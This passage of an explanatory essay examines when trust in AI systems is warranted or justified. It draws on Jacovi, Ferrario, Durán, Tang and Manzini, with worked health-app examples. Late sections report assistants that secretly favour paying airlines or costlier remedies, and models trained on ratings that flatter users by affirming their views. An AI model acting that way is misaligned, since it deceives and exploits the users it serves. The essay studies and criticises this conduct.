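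For intrinsic trust, the user must understand how the model actually reaches its decisions, and this process must match the user's prior ideas of good reasoning. For example, a user who thinks the number of commas in a text should not affect a decision about it would trust a model more on learning that it doesn't use that number. An explanation does not help if the user cannot follow it or does not know what good reasoning about the subject would look like. A layperson can easily read a small decision tree for an expert task but still cannot tell whether it is any good.

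Relying on a match between a system's reasoning and the user's prior ideas is a weak point, because those ideas may be wrong. A user who thinks that antibiotics cure colds might trust a health app that reasons from the same belief. If an update corrected the app's reasoning, the app would become more trustworthy and he would trust it less. His trust is still warranted under the definition, because changing the app's trustworthiness would change his trust. The definition should at least require trust to move in the same direction as trustworthiness.

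Extrinsic trust is essentially trust in an evaluation. Jacovi and colleagues list three ways to get it. Users can rely on an expert's opinion of the model, even if the expert, like the magazine's tester, has nothing at stake. Someone can monitor the model's performance in real use, which gives the most realistic cases but no control over which cases come up. Or someone can run the model on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers. Test sets resemble real use less closely, but their makers can design them for a particular contract, for instance to compare the model's performance on two large groups of people of different races.

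In each case, the evaluation must itself be trustworthy, meaning that a model can pass it only if it can maintain the contract. The test cases must resemble those the user will bring and have correct labels, the world must not have changed much since they were collected, and the metric must measure what the contract covers. The health app's score of 86% fails the first condition for the patient who asks mostly about a rare disease. The last condition is especially hard to meet for fairness, because it has several formal measures and no model can satisfy them all at once.

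Jacovi and colleagues say that their causal definition does not apply to trust in the developer, which they regard as trust between people. This exclusion fits poorly with some of their own contracts. A user who trusts the health app to keep her questions private depends mostly on the company, which could sell its records without changing the model.

### Changing the system and measuring again

Nobody can tell whether trust is warranted just by measuring it. Jacovi and colleagues therefore propose a protocol with three steps:

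1. Measure the user's trust.
2. Change the model's real trustworthiness, for example by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure the trust again.

They write that the amount by which trust changes indicates the level of warranted trust. Miller requires the second step in any study of whether explanations improve trust. Finding that one type of explanation produces more trust than another means nothing until the researcher knows how much trust the model deserved. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the typical test of appropriate trust is now to change a tool's trustworthiness and measure how much people rely on it.

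Suppose an unannounced update lowers the health app's overall accuracy from 86% to 60%. Before the update and again some weeks after it, a researcher asks three users what percentage of the app's answers they expect to be correct. User A regularly checks a sample of answers with a pharmacist. User B checks some too, but she is fond of the app and blames most of its errors on her own wording. User C has never checked an answer, but she read a report that another company's app with the same name was 86% accurate.

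| User | Estimate before | Estimate after | Change | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 60% | 26 points | none | none |
| B | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 9 points too high | 30 points too high |
| C | 86% | 86% | none | none | 26 points too high |

A's trust is both warranted and correct. C's estimate was correct before the update, but only by luck. The protocol reveals this because her estimate stays the same when the app changes.

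B is the problem for the account because her trust passes the causal test but is inaccurate. Her estimate fell because the app got worse, yet she overtrusted the app before the update and does so far more now. C, whose trust is unwarranted, was closer to the truth both times. If B's estimate kept falling by 5 points for every 26 that the app lost, the app's accuracy would have to drop below about 39% before her estimate was closer to the truth than C's.

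Ferrario and Loi explain that if trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, the claim that trustworthiness causes trust does not justify any specific level of trust. In their example, a physician stops checking a system's output because a new feature shows him summary statistics of its training data. They call his trust warranted but not justified. Their ideal is trust that is both, which would exclude B as well as C.

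They also mention the reverse case, justified but unwarranted trust, and compare it to Gettier's examples, but consider it of too little practical interest to discuss at length. It has more practical interest than they allow. A user can end up like C after the update without any lookalike product, if she has a sound report on last year's version of an app that the company has since changed.

The protocol and the definition can also give different results for a user with such a report. If the app had been worse last year, the report would have shown this and she would have trusted the app less, so its trustworthiness did cause her trust. But if a researcher secretly changes the app today, her estimate stays the same and she fails the protocol. The protocol detects whether trust keeps up with changes during the experiment, which depends partly on how much the user sees. If the app is now 60%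 accurate, about one in six users who check ten answers will find at least eight correct, and they might reasonably conclude that nothing has changed.

Scoring users by how much their trust changes would also be misleading. A user who cut her estimate from 86% to 10% after two bad answers would have changed it by 76 points, almost three times as much as A, but would now undertrust the app by 50 points. The definition itself is too broad because it counts trust as warranted if any change in trustworthiness could, in theory, affect it. Even the woman who likes the blue screen would presumably stop trusting the app if it began to answer in gibberish. To be useful, the test should specify a range of changes in trustworthiness and compare them with the resulting changes in the user's trust.

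Researchers can alter a system's trustworthiness in a laboratory by adding random errors to its answers, but they usually cannot do so in a hospital, where worse answers could hurt someone. Miller accepts that field studies that cannot make such changes cannot measure how explanations affect warranted trust.

### One scale for trust and accuracy

A, B and C can be compared only because both columns of figures are percentages of correct answers. The users' figures measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust itself. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, which can't be measured as a percentage of correct answers the way an app's accuracy can.

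The two percentages must also refer to the same questions. The app's accuracy would fall to 60% if it now answered 500 of the 800 common questions correctly instead of 760, and still answered 100 of the 200 rare ones. Someone who asks only about rare conditions should not change his estimate. His unchanged trust would count as unwarranted under the protocol, even though the app's performance on the contract he cares about had not changed.

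Most studies measure trust with ratings instead of percentages, which makes it harder to judge how well trust matches trustworthiness. In *AI Trust*, de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023) gave players of a mushroom-picking game an adviser that was either 96% or 60% accurate and had them rate their trust from 0 to 7. A rating of 6 is about 86% of the way up that scale, but it does not mean that the player expects 86% of the advice to be right. Researchers can use such ratings to tell whether people trust a better adviser more, but not whether anyone trusts it by the right amount.

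*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system for adjusting users' trust while they work with an AI. The system took its starting value for the AI's trustworthiness from benchmark performance, and as a result it classified every user as undertrusting the AI before they had interacted with it. The paper concludes that a gap between measured trust and measured trustworthiness may reflect incompatible measures as much as a real mismatch. The comparison is even harder when there are several contracts. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* finds no single correct way to put characteristics such as accuracy and fairness on a common scale, so an overall figure for trustworthiness would depend on how someone chose to weight them.

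One possible solution is to compare answers with answers. Miller describes a score by Schmidt and Biessmann that uses mutual information, a measure (written *I*) of how much one set of answers reveals about another. Leaving aside the time that participants take, which cancels out, the score is:

*T* = *I*(participant's answers, AI's answers) ÷ *I*(participant's answers, correct answers)

An ideal user would not score 1, although Miller reads 1 as perfectly calibrated trust, a higher score as too much trust and a lower one as too much distrust. Suppose an AI is right about 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions, with "yes" and "no" equally common and its errors evenly spread. A participant who copies every answer scores about 3.6, which sensibly counts as overtrust. A participant who accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one scores about 0.28, so perfect judgement counts as excessive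 distrust. Miller's own criticism is that the score measures agreement, and people may agree with an AI without relying on it.

### Good and bad reasons in medicine

Doctors and patients rarely have any of these figures, so classifying their reasons for trust or distrust may help them more. Starke and Ienca (2022), in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, combine three questions: whether a person trusts or distrusts a medical AI, whether the AI is trustworthy, and whether the person's reason is a good one. They illustrate each of the eight resulting cases with an AI system and a human practitioner. Their examples for AI follow.

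| Attitude | Good reason | Bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts a trustworthy system | Its validation and past performance | It is convenient to use |
| Trusts an untrustworthy system | Its advice for one patient agrees with human judgement | Its developer markets it aggressively |
| Distrusts a trustworthy system | It gave dangerous, outlying advice in one case | An antisemitic belief about the developer's chief executive |
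| Distrusts an untrustworthy system | The patient belongs to an ethnic minority and knows that its training data came only from other groups | An unfounded belief that the chief executive belongs to a secret cabal |

Starke and Ienca consider trust or distrust well placed in only two of the eight cases, when someone trusts a trustworthy system for a good reason or distrusts an untrustworthy one for a good reason. In their example of the first, a patient trusts a physician because of her education, experience and licence. Another patient trusts the same physician because she is a distant friend of his sister-in-law. He gets the same treatment, but his reason for trusting her could just as easily have led him to a bad doctor.

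In two of the cases of misplaced trust or distrust, people have a good reason but apply it too broadly. A charlatan's advice on lung cancer may for once agree with the guidelines of the European Society for Medical Oncology, which is a reason to follow that advice but not to believe what he says next. For AI, Starke and Ienca mention Watson for Oncology, a system that suggested overly aggressive treatments for cancer patients. A patient who received one sound recommendation from such a system could be in danger if he trusted it from then on. In the other case, a patient may be right to reject one odd recommendation from an approved system, but he loses a useful tool if he then ignores the system altogether.

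This second patient resembles user B. A real fault in the system caused his distrust, so the distrust passes the causal test, but it is much stronger than one fault supports. Because the classification has no degrees, it can show that he is wrong but not by how much.

Ferrario and Loi think that Jacovi and colleagues go too far in holding that only warranted trust is ethically desirable, since unwarranted trust could sometimes benefit everyone affected. Starke and Ienca accept that such trust may do no harm in a particular case, but they object to it as a general practice because someone who trusts without looking into trustworthiness is likely to trust bad systems too. They offer no data for this claim, but it is plausible when people trust for a reason like convenience, because bad apps can be just as easy to use as good ones.

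They also point out that misplaced distrust does not always harm the same people. A patient who rejects a good physician because she is Black harms himself and wrongs her, while one who rejects a good AI system out of prejudice against its maker mainly harms himself, by giving up a tool that might have helped him.

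## The view that a reliable way of judging justifies the belief

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Tang (2016), in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, gives the example of a man who believes through wishful thinking that he will soon be a millionaire. His belief is unjustified because wishful thinking seldom leads to the truth. If he believes that it is raining because he has looked carefully out of the window, that belief is justified as long as looking out of windows is reliable, whether or not he knows that it is. Reliabilism also explains what is wrong with picking apps for their convenience, since someone who does so will end up with bad apps about as often as good ones.

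The theory goes back to a 1979 paper by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, which several epistemologists later recognised as a turning point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*. Under this theory, the woman who trusts the health app because she likes its blue screen has an unjustified belief, since blue screens are no guide to accuracy. The woman who read a careful laboratory report on the wrong app has a justified belief, even though it was true only by luck, because reading such reports usually leads to true beliefs. On the causal account, however, her trust was unwarranted.

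### Reliability in the algorithm

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies reliabilism to computer simulations. A simulation runs through too many steps for any human to check them all, a problem the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls epistemic opacity. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could believe almost none. Under Durán and Formanek's *computational reliabilism*, a scientist is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time.

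Ordinary reliabilism would stop there. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher who thinks a method is reliable must be able to give reasons, since otherwise the theory could not explain why scientists bother to test their methods. They list four sources of such reasons:

- *Verification and validation*: checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
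- *Robustness analysis*: checking whether differently built models agree. In their example, researchers compared two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic, one of which represented the Italian population person by person.
- *A history of successes and failures* in earlier uses.
- *Expert knowledge*, which they consider rather weak by itself.

These sources must be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

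A good track record can mislead. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused navigation software that worked well on Ariane 4. But the new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal velocity value became too large for the space the program allowed.

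Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the view to medicine. They imagine "dose-AI", a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that because the algorithm is reliable, staff are justified in believing that the dose it produces is right, even if nobody can follow the calculation. They doubt that a second program, built to display how the first one works, could provide this justification by itself, because nobody can fully check the second program either and trust in it would also need to be justified.

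They do not think a justified belief is enough for a doctor to act on. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe, while another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Both doctors can believe the algorithm and still have to decide which risk to take.

Computational reliabilism justifies belief in a system's results, which is different from belief in the system. The woman who likes the app's blue screen asks only about common complaints, which the app usually gets right. Her beliefs about sprains are therefore justified, because they come from a reliable algorithm, but her belief that the app is good gains no support. Under a theory that locates reliability in the algorithm, her beliefs about sprains are as justified as those of someone who tested the app.

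In *Through the Sands of Time* (2023), Ferrario raises another problem, which is that computational reliabilism explains trustworthy results by a reliable system, and a reliable system by its tendency to give trustworthy results. This is circular unless "trustworthy" is defined separately. Defining it as "accurate" would break the circle, but the account would then not cover privacy or fairness.

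Durán does not seem to think that accuracy is enough to justify a belief. In an unpublished manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, he discusses a neural network that two computer scientists trained on about 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from non-criminals. It classified about 95% of them correctly. Durán argues that, however accurate the network is, its output cannot justify believing that a person is a criminal, because facial traits alone cannot support that belief.

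A reliabilist could reach the same verdict by counting true and false beliefs. About 730 of the photos, or 39%, showed people who were wanted or convicted. Suppose instead that one person in a hundred is a criminal, and that the network correctly classifies 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 criminals and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 others, so only 16% of those it flagged would be criminals. This argument uses only the original idea of reliability, but Durán's relies on further scientific standards. He would have to say how these enter the definition of a reliable system.

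### Ferrario's account

In *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, Ferrario (2024) applies the idea of reliability to how the user judges a system rather than to the algorithm.

The first is that trustworthiness changes. He writes a system's actual trustworthiness at time *t* as *Tw*(*t*), which combines properties such as accuracy and fairness. Designers estimate it by testing the system before launch. After launch, doctors adopt new drugs or customers change their habits, and the system is used on cases unlike those tested. Its actual trustworthiness tends to fall until the designers redesign the system, and nobody knows exactly what it is at any time.

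Second, Ferrario replaces yes-or-no belief with *credence*, a degree of confidence from 0 to 1. A physician may be very confident that a system for reading X-rays won't break down, because it has run for months without interruption, but much less confident in its accuracy after recent mistakes. Her overall credence *c*(*t*) that the system is trustworthy can reflect both. Ferrario treats this number as the system's perceived trustworthiness.

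A credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false, so it needs something else to match. Ferrario uses an objective chance. Suppose a company installs many copies of a system, all equally trustworthy at first, and its designers set a threshold *a*, the lowest level at which a copy still counts as trustworthy. The chance that a copy meets this threshold at time *t* is:

*r*(*t*) = probability that *Tw*(*t*) ≥ *a*

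A credence is *vindicated* if it equals that chance:

*c*(*t*) = *r*(*t*)

When this holds, Ferrario also calls the user's perceived trustworthiness calibrated. But a user could hit the right number by guessing, so vindication is not enough for justification. A credence is *justified* if and only if a reliable process of assessment caused it. A process is reliable if it tends to produce a high proportion of credences that fall within a small margin *ε* of the chance:

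|*c*(*t*) − *r*(*t*)| ≤ *ε*

Without the margin, hardly any real process would qualify.

### A hundred clinics

Suppose 100 clinics offer the health app to their patients, and the designers require it to answer at least 85% of questions correctly. The app correctly answers 95% of questions about common conditions and 50% of questions about rare ones. At launch, 20% of the questions at every clinic are about rare conditions, so the app is 86% accurate and meets the threshold everywhere. A year later, that share has risen to 30% at 20 of the clinics. The app is as accurate as before on each type of question, but its overall accuracy at those clinics has fallen to 81.5%. It now meets the threshold at 80 of the 100 clinics, so the chance that it does so at a randomly chosen clinic is 0.8.

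Five doctors have each assessed the app. Ferrario offers two ways to score their credences. The linear score is 1 − |*c* − *r*|, and the Brier score is 1 − (*c* − *r*)². (Forecasters use a different Brier score, which compares a credence with what actually happened and is better when lower.)

| Doctor's credence | Distance from 0.8 | Within 0.1? | Linear score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
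| 0.75 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.9975 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.9975 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.9900 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | No | 0.85 | 0.9775 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | No | 0.60 | 0.8400 |
| Average | 0.15 | 3 of 5 | 0.85 | 0.9605 |

The Brier score squares the distance, so it barely penalises small errors. The last doctor is eight times as far from the chance as the first and therefore loses 64 times as many points.

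None of the five credences is vindicated, because none is exactly 0.8. If all five doctors used the same process, their credences, including the 0.40, are all justified if that process is reliable and all unjustified if it is not. A sixth doctor who picked 0.8 out of a hat would have a vindicated but unjustified credence.

Ferrario measures how reliable a process is over a period by taking the average score and dividing it by 1 + *ε*:

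reliability = average score ÷ (1 + *ε*)

The five doctors' process gets 0.77 on the linear score and 0.87 on the Brier score when *ε* is 0.1. A process that always matched the chance exactly would get 0.91, and it could reach 1 only if *ε* were zero.

This measure does not fit the definition well. If the margin widens to 0.15, four of the five credences fall within it instead of three, so the process is more reliable by the definition, but its measured reliability on the linear score drops from 0.77 to 0.74. The measure can also rank processes in the wrong order. If five doctors all held a credence of 0.69, every credence would fall outside the margin of 0.1, yet their linear score would be 0.89, better than the 0.85 of the group in the table. Researchers who adopt Ferrario's definition would do better to report the share of credences within the margin alongside the average score.

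### How reliable is reliable enough

It is unclear whether three out of five counts as a "high proportion". Tang thinks the vagueness is harmless, since the ordinary notion of justification is vague too, and suggests that the standard may vary with context. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the standard should rise with the stakes. They cite a well-known philosophical example in which a driver sees a long queue at his bank on a Friday and goes home, remembering that the bank opens on Saturdays. People are inclined to say that he knows the bank will be open if a late deposit means a small fine, but that he doesn't know and should check the hours if it means disaster.

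Philosophers dispute whether the stakes can affect what someone knows. Those who think they can't may say that the driver knows the same thing in both cases but has more reason to check when the stakes are higher. The arithmetic of checking works the same way. Both views lead to the same advice, but this one separates whether a user is right about the app from what she should do about it.

Humphreys has objected that counting successes ignores how bad the failures are. Durán illustrates the objection with a face-recognition program that almost always identifies the right suspect but once places an innocent person at a crime scene. One such error hardly changes the success rate, but Humphreys thinks it can be reason enough to stop calling the program reliable. Durán considers this a serious challenge to reliabilism. The objection also applies to ways of judging systems. A hospital's approval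 procedure might be right about 99 systems in 100 and wrong about the one that calculates chemotherapy doses. Neither of Ferrario's scores would give that mistake more weight than the same mistake about a system that books appointments.

### Which process counts

Schmidt and Blatt object that computational reliabilism leaves out the person interpreting the computer's result, even though a belief based on that result also depends on the interpretation. In their example, a robot that explores dangerous buildings for the police labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that it is certainly a door, while one who knows the system's limits will be more careful. So the same label can be part of an unreliable process for the first operator and a reliable one for the second.

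Including the person raises an old objection to reliabilism, which Conee and Feldman press in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). A reliabilist must say which type of process produced a belief, but the process behind any belief belongs to many types at once. The man with the rare blood disorder came to believe in the health app by following his doctor's advice, which usually works. He also judged its answers about blood disorders by a dozen answers about colds and sprains, which works badly. Whether his belief is justified depends on which description of the process counts, and reliabilism alone doesn't determine that.

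Tang borrows a partial solution from the philosopher William Alston, who held that the relevant type is the one that matches the psychological mechanism that actually produced the belief. If the man would have believed in any app his doctor recommended, the relevant process is believing his doctor about apps, and the colds and sprains don't matter. If he would have dropped the app after a few wrong answers, the dozen checks were part of the process. The question is then about the man's psychology, which a researcher could investigate by varying what he is told. This solution assumes that a single definite mechanism lies behind each belief, and Tang does not claim to have fully solved the problem.

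The difficulty also affects Ferrario's measure. The average of 0.85 describes a process only if the five doctors judged the app in the same way. If four of them read an audit and the fifth went by the colour of the screen, the average mixes two processes, so it doesn't describe either one.

### The objective chance

Ferrario accepts that people usually don't know the chance that a system is trustworthy, and says this chance plays a mainly theoretical role in his account. Users can have justified credences without knowing it, because reliabilism requires only that the process that forms those credences is reliable. But a researcher who wants to measure reliability needs a figure, which Ferrario suggests estimating from the system's history, including how often its makers have retrained it and how often it has seriously malfunctioned.

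Such estimates are rough even in the example. If each of 100 independent copies has a 0.8 chance of passing, the number that pass will usually be between 72 and 88. Copies are often not independent. When a company runs one model on its own servers for everybody, a fault in the model affects every user at once. The chance also depends on where the designers set the threshold. If they lowered it from 85% to 81%, the app would pass at all 100 clinics and the chance would rise from 0.8 to 1, although no patient would get a better answer.

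Using the chance as the target has a deeper problem. Ferrario takes his account from a theory that Tang calls "(Probability)", which Tang set out in order to reject. One of Tang's objections is that an all-knowing being would be certain of every truth, so its credences would never match a chance between 0 and 1. The theory would count those credences as badly formed, though they could not be better.

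For a more ordinary example, suppose that each of the 100 clinics has a doctor who knows from careful records whether the app meets the threshold there. Eighty doctors have a credence of 1 and twenty have a credence of 0, and all of them are right. But the chance is 0.8, so eighty of them miss it by 0.2 and twenty by 0.8. Their average linear score is 0.68, worse than the five doctors' 0.85, and none of them is within the margin. If they ignored their records and all said 0.8, they would score a perfect 1.

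Ferrario could reply that each clinic's copy has its own chance, which is 1 where the app passes and 0 where it fails. The doctors with records would then score 1. But another doctor might have no records and have read only that the app passes at 80 clinics in 100. A credence of 0.8 seems exactly right for her, yet it would be 0.2 or 0.8 away from the chance at her clinic. Tang makes this objection with the example of Jack, who is known to tell the truth 60% of the time. If someone has only Jack's word as evidence, a credence of 0.6 in what he says seems justified, even though each of his statements may already have a chance of 1 or 0.

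Tang's remedy is to judge a credence against the evidence behind it. On his theory, a credence of 0.8 is justified if about 80% of beliefs held with that credence on the same kind of evidence would be true, and if the person has no fuller evidence that would give a different figure. A doctor who has read only the overall figure is therefore justified in holding 0.8, while those with records are justified in being certain. A doctor who has records but ignores them and says 0.8 is not justified. The theory is still a form of reliabilism, because the frequency of true beliefs is a fact about the world that the doctor may not know, but the theory also takes her evidence into account. Ferrario's account would be stronger if he had built it on this theory instead.

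### Confidence and level

Ferrario's equation of credence with perceived trustworthiness causes a separate problem, because a person can be certain that a system is only moderately good. Suppose that three doctors consider whether the app answers at least 85% of questions correctly at their clinic:

| What the doctor thinks | Expected accuracy | Credence that it meets 85% |
|---|---|---|
| It is certainly 86% accurate | 86% | 1 |
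| It is certainly 84% accurate | 84% | 0 |
| It is equally likely to be 99% or 60% accurate | 79.5% | 0.5 |

The first two doctors have almost the same opinion of the app's accuracy, but their credences that it is good enough are as far apart as possible. The third doctor expects the app to be less accurate than the second does, but has a higher credence that it is good enough. A person's estimate of a system's level therefore differs from her confidence that the system has passed a threshold, and a study would need to ask for both.

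Users who want to know when to check an answer need the first number. In the earlier arithmetic, it was worth calling a pharmacist if the chance of an error was above 10%. Users can't tell whether it is above 10% from a credence of 0.8 that the app meets its threshold. Even a credence of 1 wouldn't be enough, since an app that meets the threshold can still get up to 15% of its answers wrong. Ferrario's credence is more useful for a single decision about the whole system, such as whether a clinic should keep offering it.

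### Silent updates

Goldman used an espresso machine to explain the value of reliability. If a reliable machine has made a good cup today and you can still use it tomorrow, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too. Durán and Formanek quote this example to support their view. But a provider can change an AI system overnight without telling anyone, so tomorrow's system may be different even if it looks the same.

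Suppose a doctor learns from an audit in January that the app meets its threshold at 80 of 100 clinics, and she holds a credence of 0.8 all year. At the end of September the provider replaces the model with a cheaper one, and the app now passes at only 10 of the clinics. Her credence matches the chance exactly for the first nine months, which scores 1, and is 0.7 too high for the last three, which scores 0.3. Over the whole year her average linear score is 0.825, and she is inside the margin for nine of the twelve months. Over the last three months alone, her average is 0.3 and she is never inside the margin.

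Whether she is still justified in December depends on which period counts, and Ferrario's definition doesn't specify one. It is better to ask how accurate her method tends to be across many products and years. If providers rarely make changes this large, relying on an audit for a year is a reliable method, and she is justified in December but unlucky. If they often do, her method was unreliable from the start, and she was unjustified even in January, when her credence was exactly right. A provider that makes frequent unannounced changes can therefore undermine its users' justification before any of those changes does harm. Users could regain it with a method that detects changes, such as testing a few answers each month or relying only on audits that name the current version.

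Ferrario proposes experiments in which participants would use a system that stays stable, degrades slowly or degrades quickly. Researchers would vary what participants learn about the system's history, such as whether they see a dated certification label. Because the researchers would control how the system degrades, they could estimate the chance much better than anyone can outside a laboratory.

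The app may also no longer be the same system after an update. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues that a system's identity depends on its trustworthiness. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) summarises his criterion as follows: a system persists over time if it keeps the same function, required capabilities and level of trustworthiness. By this standard, the September update created a new system, so the January audit assessed a system that no longer exists.

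Taken literally, the criterion is too strict. The app at the 20 clinics where patients began to ask rare questions more often would also count as a new system, although nobody had modified it. Ferrario's earlier idea of one system whose trustworthiness falls over time would make no sense either. Allowing small changes in level would avoid this. But the doctor only needs to know whether the January audit is still a good guide to the app her patients use. That depends only on how much the app's performance has changed, so she doesn't need to decide whether it is still the same system.

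## The view that the user's evidence justifies the trust

The doctor who relies on the January audit can't find out how often providers replace their models without telling anyone. For a reliabilist, whether she is justified still depends on that frequency. Manzini and colleagues instead make justification depend on the evidence she has, calling trust justified if it is "well-founded in light of the evidence presented". If the audit was careful and she has seen no sign of a change since, she has good reason to trust the app in December.

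They developed this view for advanced AI assistants, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user, such as organising a birthday party and paying for the venue. All six worked for Google, which makes such assistants, though much of what they propose would place demands on companies like Google.

### Two senses of justified trust

Trust can be called justified either because the user's evidence supports it or because the system is in fact trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first justified trust and the second well-grounded trust.

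Manzini and colleagues say that the second sense is what ultimately matters, but they work with the first because users have only their evidence to go on. The advice to trust an app only if it is trustworthy is correct, but nobody can follow it directly. A user can, however, look for a test report.

Manzini and colleagues hold that good evidence permits a user to trust a system but doesn't require it, so a user who declines makes no mistake. This seems right for someone who believes driverless taxis are safe but still prefers not to ride in one.

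The benefits of trusting don't count as evidence of trustworthiness. The encyclopedia gives the example of emergency patients who trust their physicians because doing so keeps them calm. That may be a sensible reason to trust, but it doesn't show whether the physicians are any good.

Two users with different evidence can be justified in taking opposite attitudes to the same app. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) notes that people may rationally distrust AI systems after experiences of surveillance or discrimination, even if the systems formally comply with ethical principles. A woman whose employer once got hold of her medical records has more reason than her neighbour to doubt the health app's privacy promise.

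The definition makes it too easy for people who avoid evidence to count as having justified trust. Suppose a user reads one good review of the app and then refuses to open an article about its failures. Her evidence supports trust, but only because she avoided the article. Schmidt and Blatt hold that people who act on a computer's results can't just assume the results are correct and must assess the system properly. A better definition would also count the evidence a user could reasonably have gathered.

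Trust also affects how people read their evidence. The encyclopedia describes trust as giving us "blinkered vision", which makes us resist signs that we are wrong about someone. User B blamed the app's errors on her own wording, so she read the evidence as supporting her inflated estimate. Her trust counts as unjustified only if we judge it by what the wrong answers showed, rather than by how she read them.

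### Competence, alignment and the developer

Manzini and colleagues say that users need evidence about two qualities. *Competence* is having the skills to do what one is supposed to do. *Alignment* is fitting the user's values and interests, and it combines what Mayer and colleagues called integrity and benevolence. Either quality can be missing in the assistant or in its developer, so trust can go wrong in four ways.

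| | In the assistant | In the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence** | A user with no financial expertise lets an assistant manage her money and can't spot its bad recommendations | A user accepts a developer's assurance that an assistant is safe, but the developer lacks the skill to make it so |
| **Alignment** | A medical assistant trained on a Reddit forum of non-experts gives advice that sounds compelling but is unsafe | A user thinks his assistant books holidays to suit him, but by design it favours airlines and hotels that paid for access |

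The Reddit example could equally go in the box above it. Manzini and colleagues treat it as an accidental failure of alignment because the developer did not want unsafe advice, but a patient who receives that advice would probably call the assistant incompetent. The distinction between competence and alignment is clearer when applied to developers, since a company can be able to serve its users and choose not to.

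The holiday assistant may be excellent at finding flights, but it shows why evidence of competence is not enough. Similarly, suppose that 200 of the health app's 800 common questions are about which remedy to buy, and that for each, two remedies work equally well, one costing $5 and the other $13. The app always names the more expensive one because its manufacturer pays the company. These answers are medically correct, so they don't lower the app's accuracy of 95%, but users who follow them spend a total of $1,600 more than they need to. A test of accuracy would not reveal this, but a pharmacist who compared prices would notice it quickly.

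Users need evidence about the developer partly because the developer decides what the assistant will do next. Lange (2026) points out in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that users can't see a developer's training data, evaluations or plans for revision, so they can't verify that a system is working in their interests. An assistant designed to keep people engaged may agree with a judgement it should have questioned. Each answer can look helpful by itself, and the effect on the user may appear only over months of conversations. The developer can analyse those conversations in bulk, while the user reads them one at a time.

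Lange argues that developers of assistants that people use over long periods are *fiduciaries*, meaning that, like trustees, they have undertaken to act in someone else's interest. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a business she profits from does wrong even if the investment succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgement made under such a conflict of interest. Similarly, a user has some reason to doubt an assistant's advice if the company behind it earns more the longer she chats, even if every answer she has checked was fine.

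But the profit motive alone is weak evidence against a developer. Lange distinguishes three things that a developer might train a system to increase: measures of benefit to the user, which create no conflict of interest; satisfaction ratings, which are an imperfect substitute for benefit; and engagement tied to revenue, which does create a conflict. A user would therefore learn more from knowing which of these a company pursues than from knowing that it wants to make money. Legal scholars dispute whether fiduciary duties should extend to digital platforms generally, and Lange does not claim that they should, but users can treat a conflict of interest as evidence however that dispute ends.

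People can also be too suspicious. Manzini and colleagues worry that distrust of assistants that do serve their users could widen inequality. Older people and communities that earlier technologies left worse off may be more distrustful, and so miss out on benefits such as personalised education. If their distrust rests on experience, their evidence may still justify it, and the remedy is to give them better evidence.

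### Performance trust and moral trust

Psychologists have found a similar division in what people believe about AI. Everett and colleagues distinguish *performance trust*, which concerns whether a system is reliable and capable, from *moral trust*, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. These four qualities come from a questionnaire by the psychologists Malle and Ullman. One kind of trust does not guarantee the other. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) gives the example of military AI. A system's skill at acquiring targets may be no evidence of its moral characteristics, although the laws of war sometimes require holding fire.

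Moral trust requires only that people judge the AI as if it had morals, whether or not it does. It differs from alignment in Manzini and colleagues' sense, which depends on whether the assistant and its developer actually serve the user. Someone might have a great deal of moral trust in the health app simply because it is polite.

The relative importance of performance and morality varies with the system. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint on 20 AI systems in which both were associated with overall trust. Performance was the stronger indicator for systems such as Google Maps, and morality was the stronger indicator for systems such as autonomous killer drones.

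A study that measures only performance trust can therefore miss what worries people. Of the 12 questionnaires that Everett and colleagues compare, six cover both performance and morality. A widely used one combines "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" in a single scale. A user who finds the health app accurate but suspects it sells her data could therefore get the same middling score as one who thinks it honest but often wrong. One of the other questionnaires includes a question about whether the developers are trustworthy, which is closer to what Manzini and colleagues have in mind.

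A user's feeling that an assistant shares her values is poor evidence that it serves her interests. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites earlier work in which users trusted AI agents more when the agents' values seemed similar to their own. But Lange describes how training on human ratings teaches models to affirm users' views, because raters reward affirmation. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which people saw such flattering systems as more intelligent and more moral. A user's feeling of alignment could therefore grow stronger as an assistant becomes less likely to tell her she is wrong.

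### Three levels of evidence

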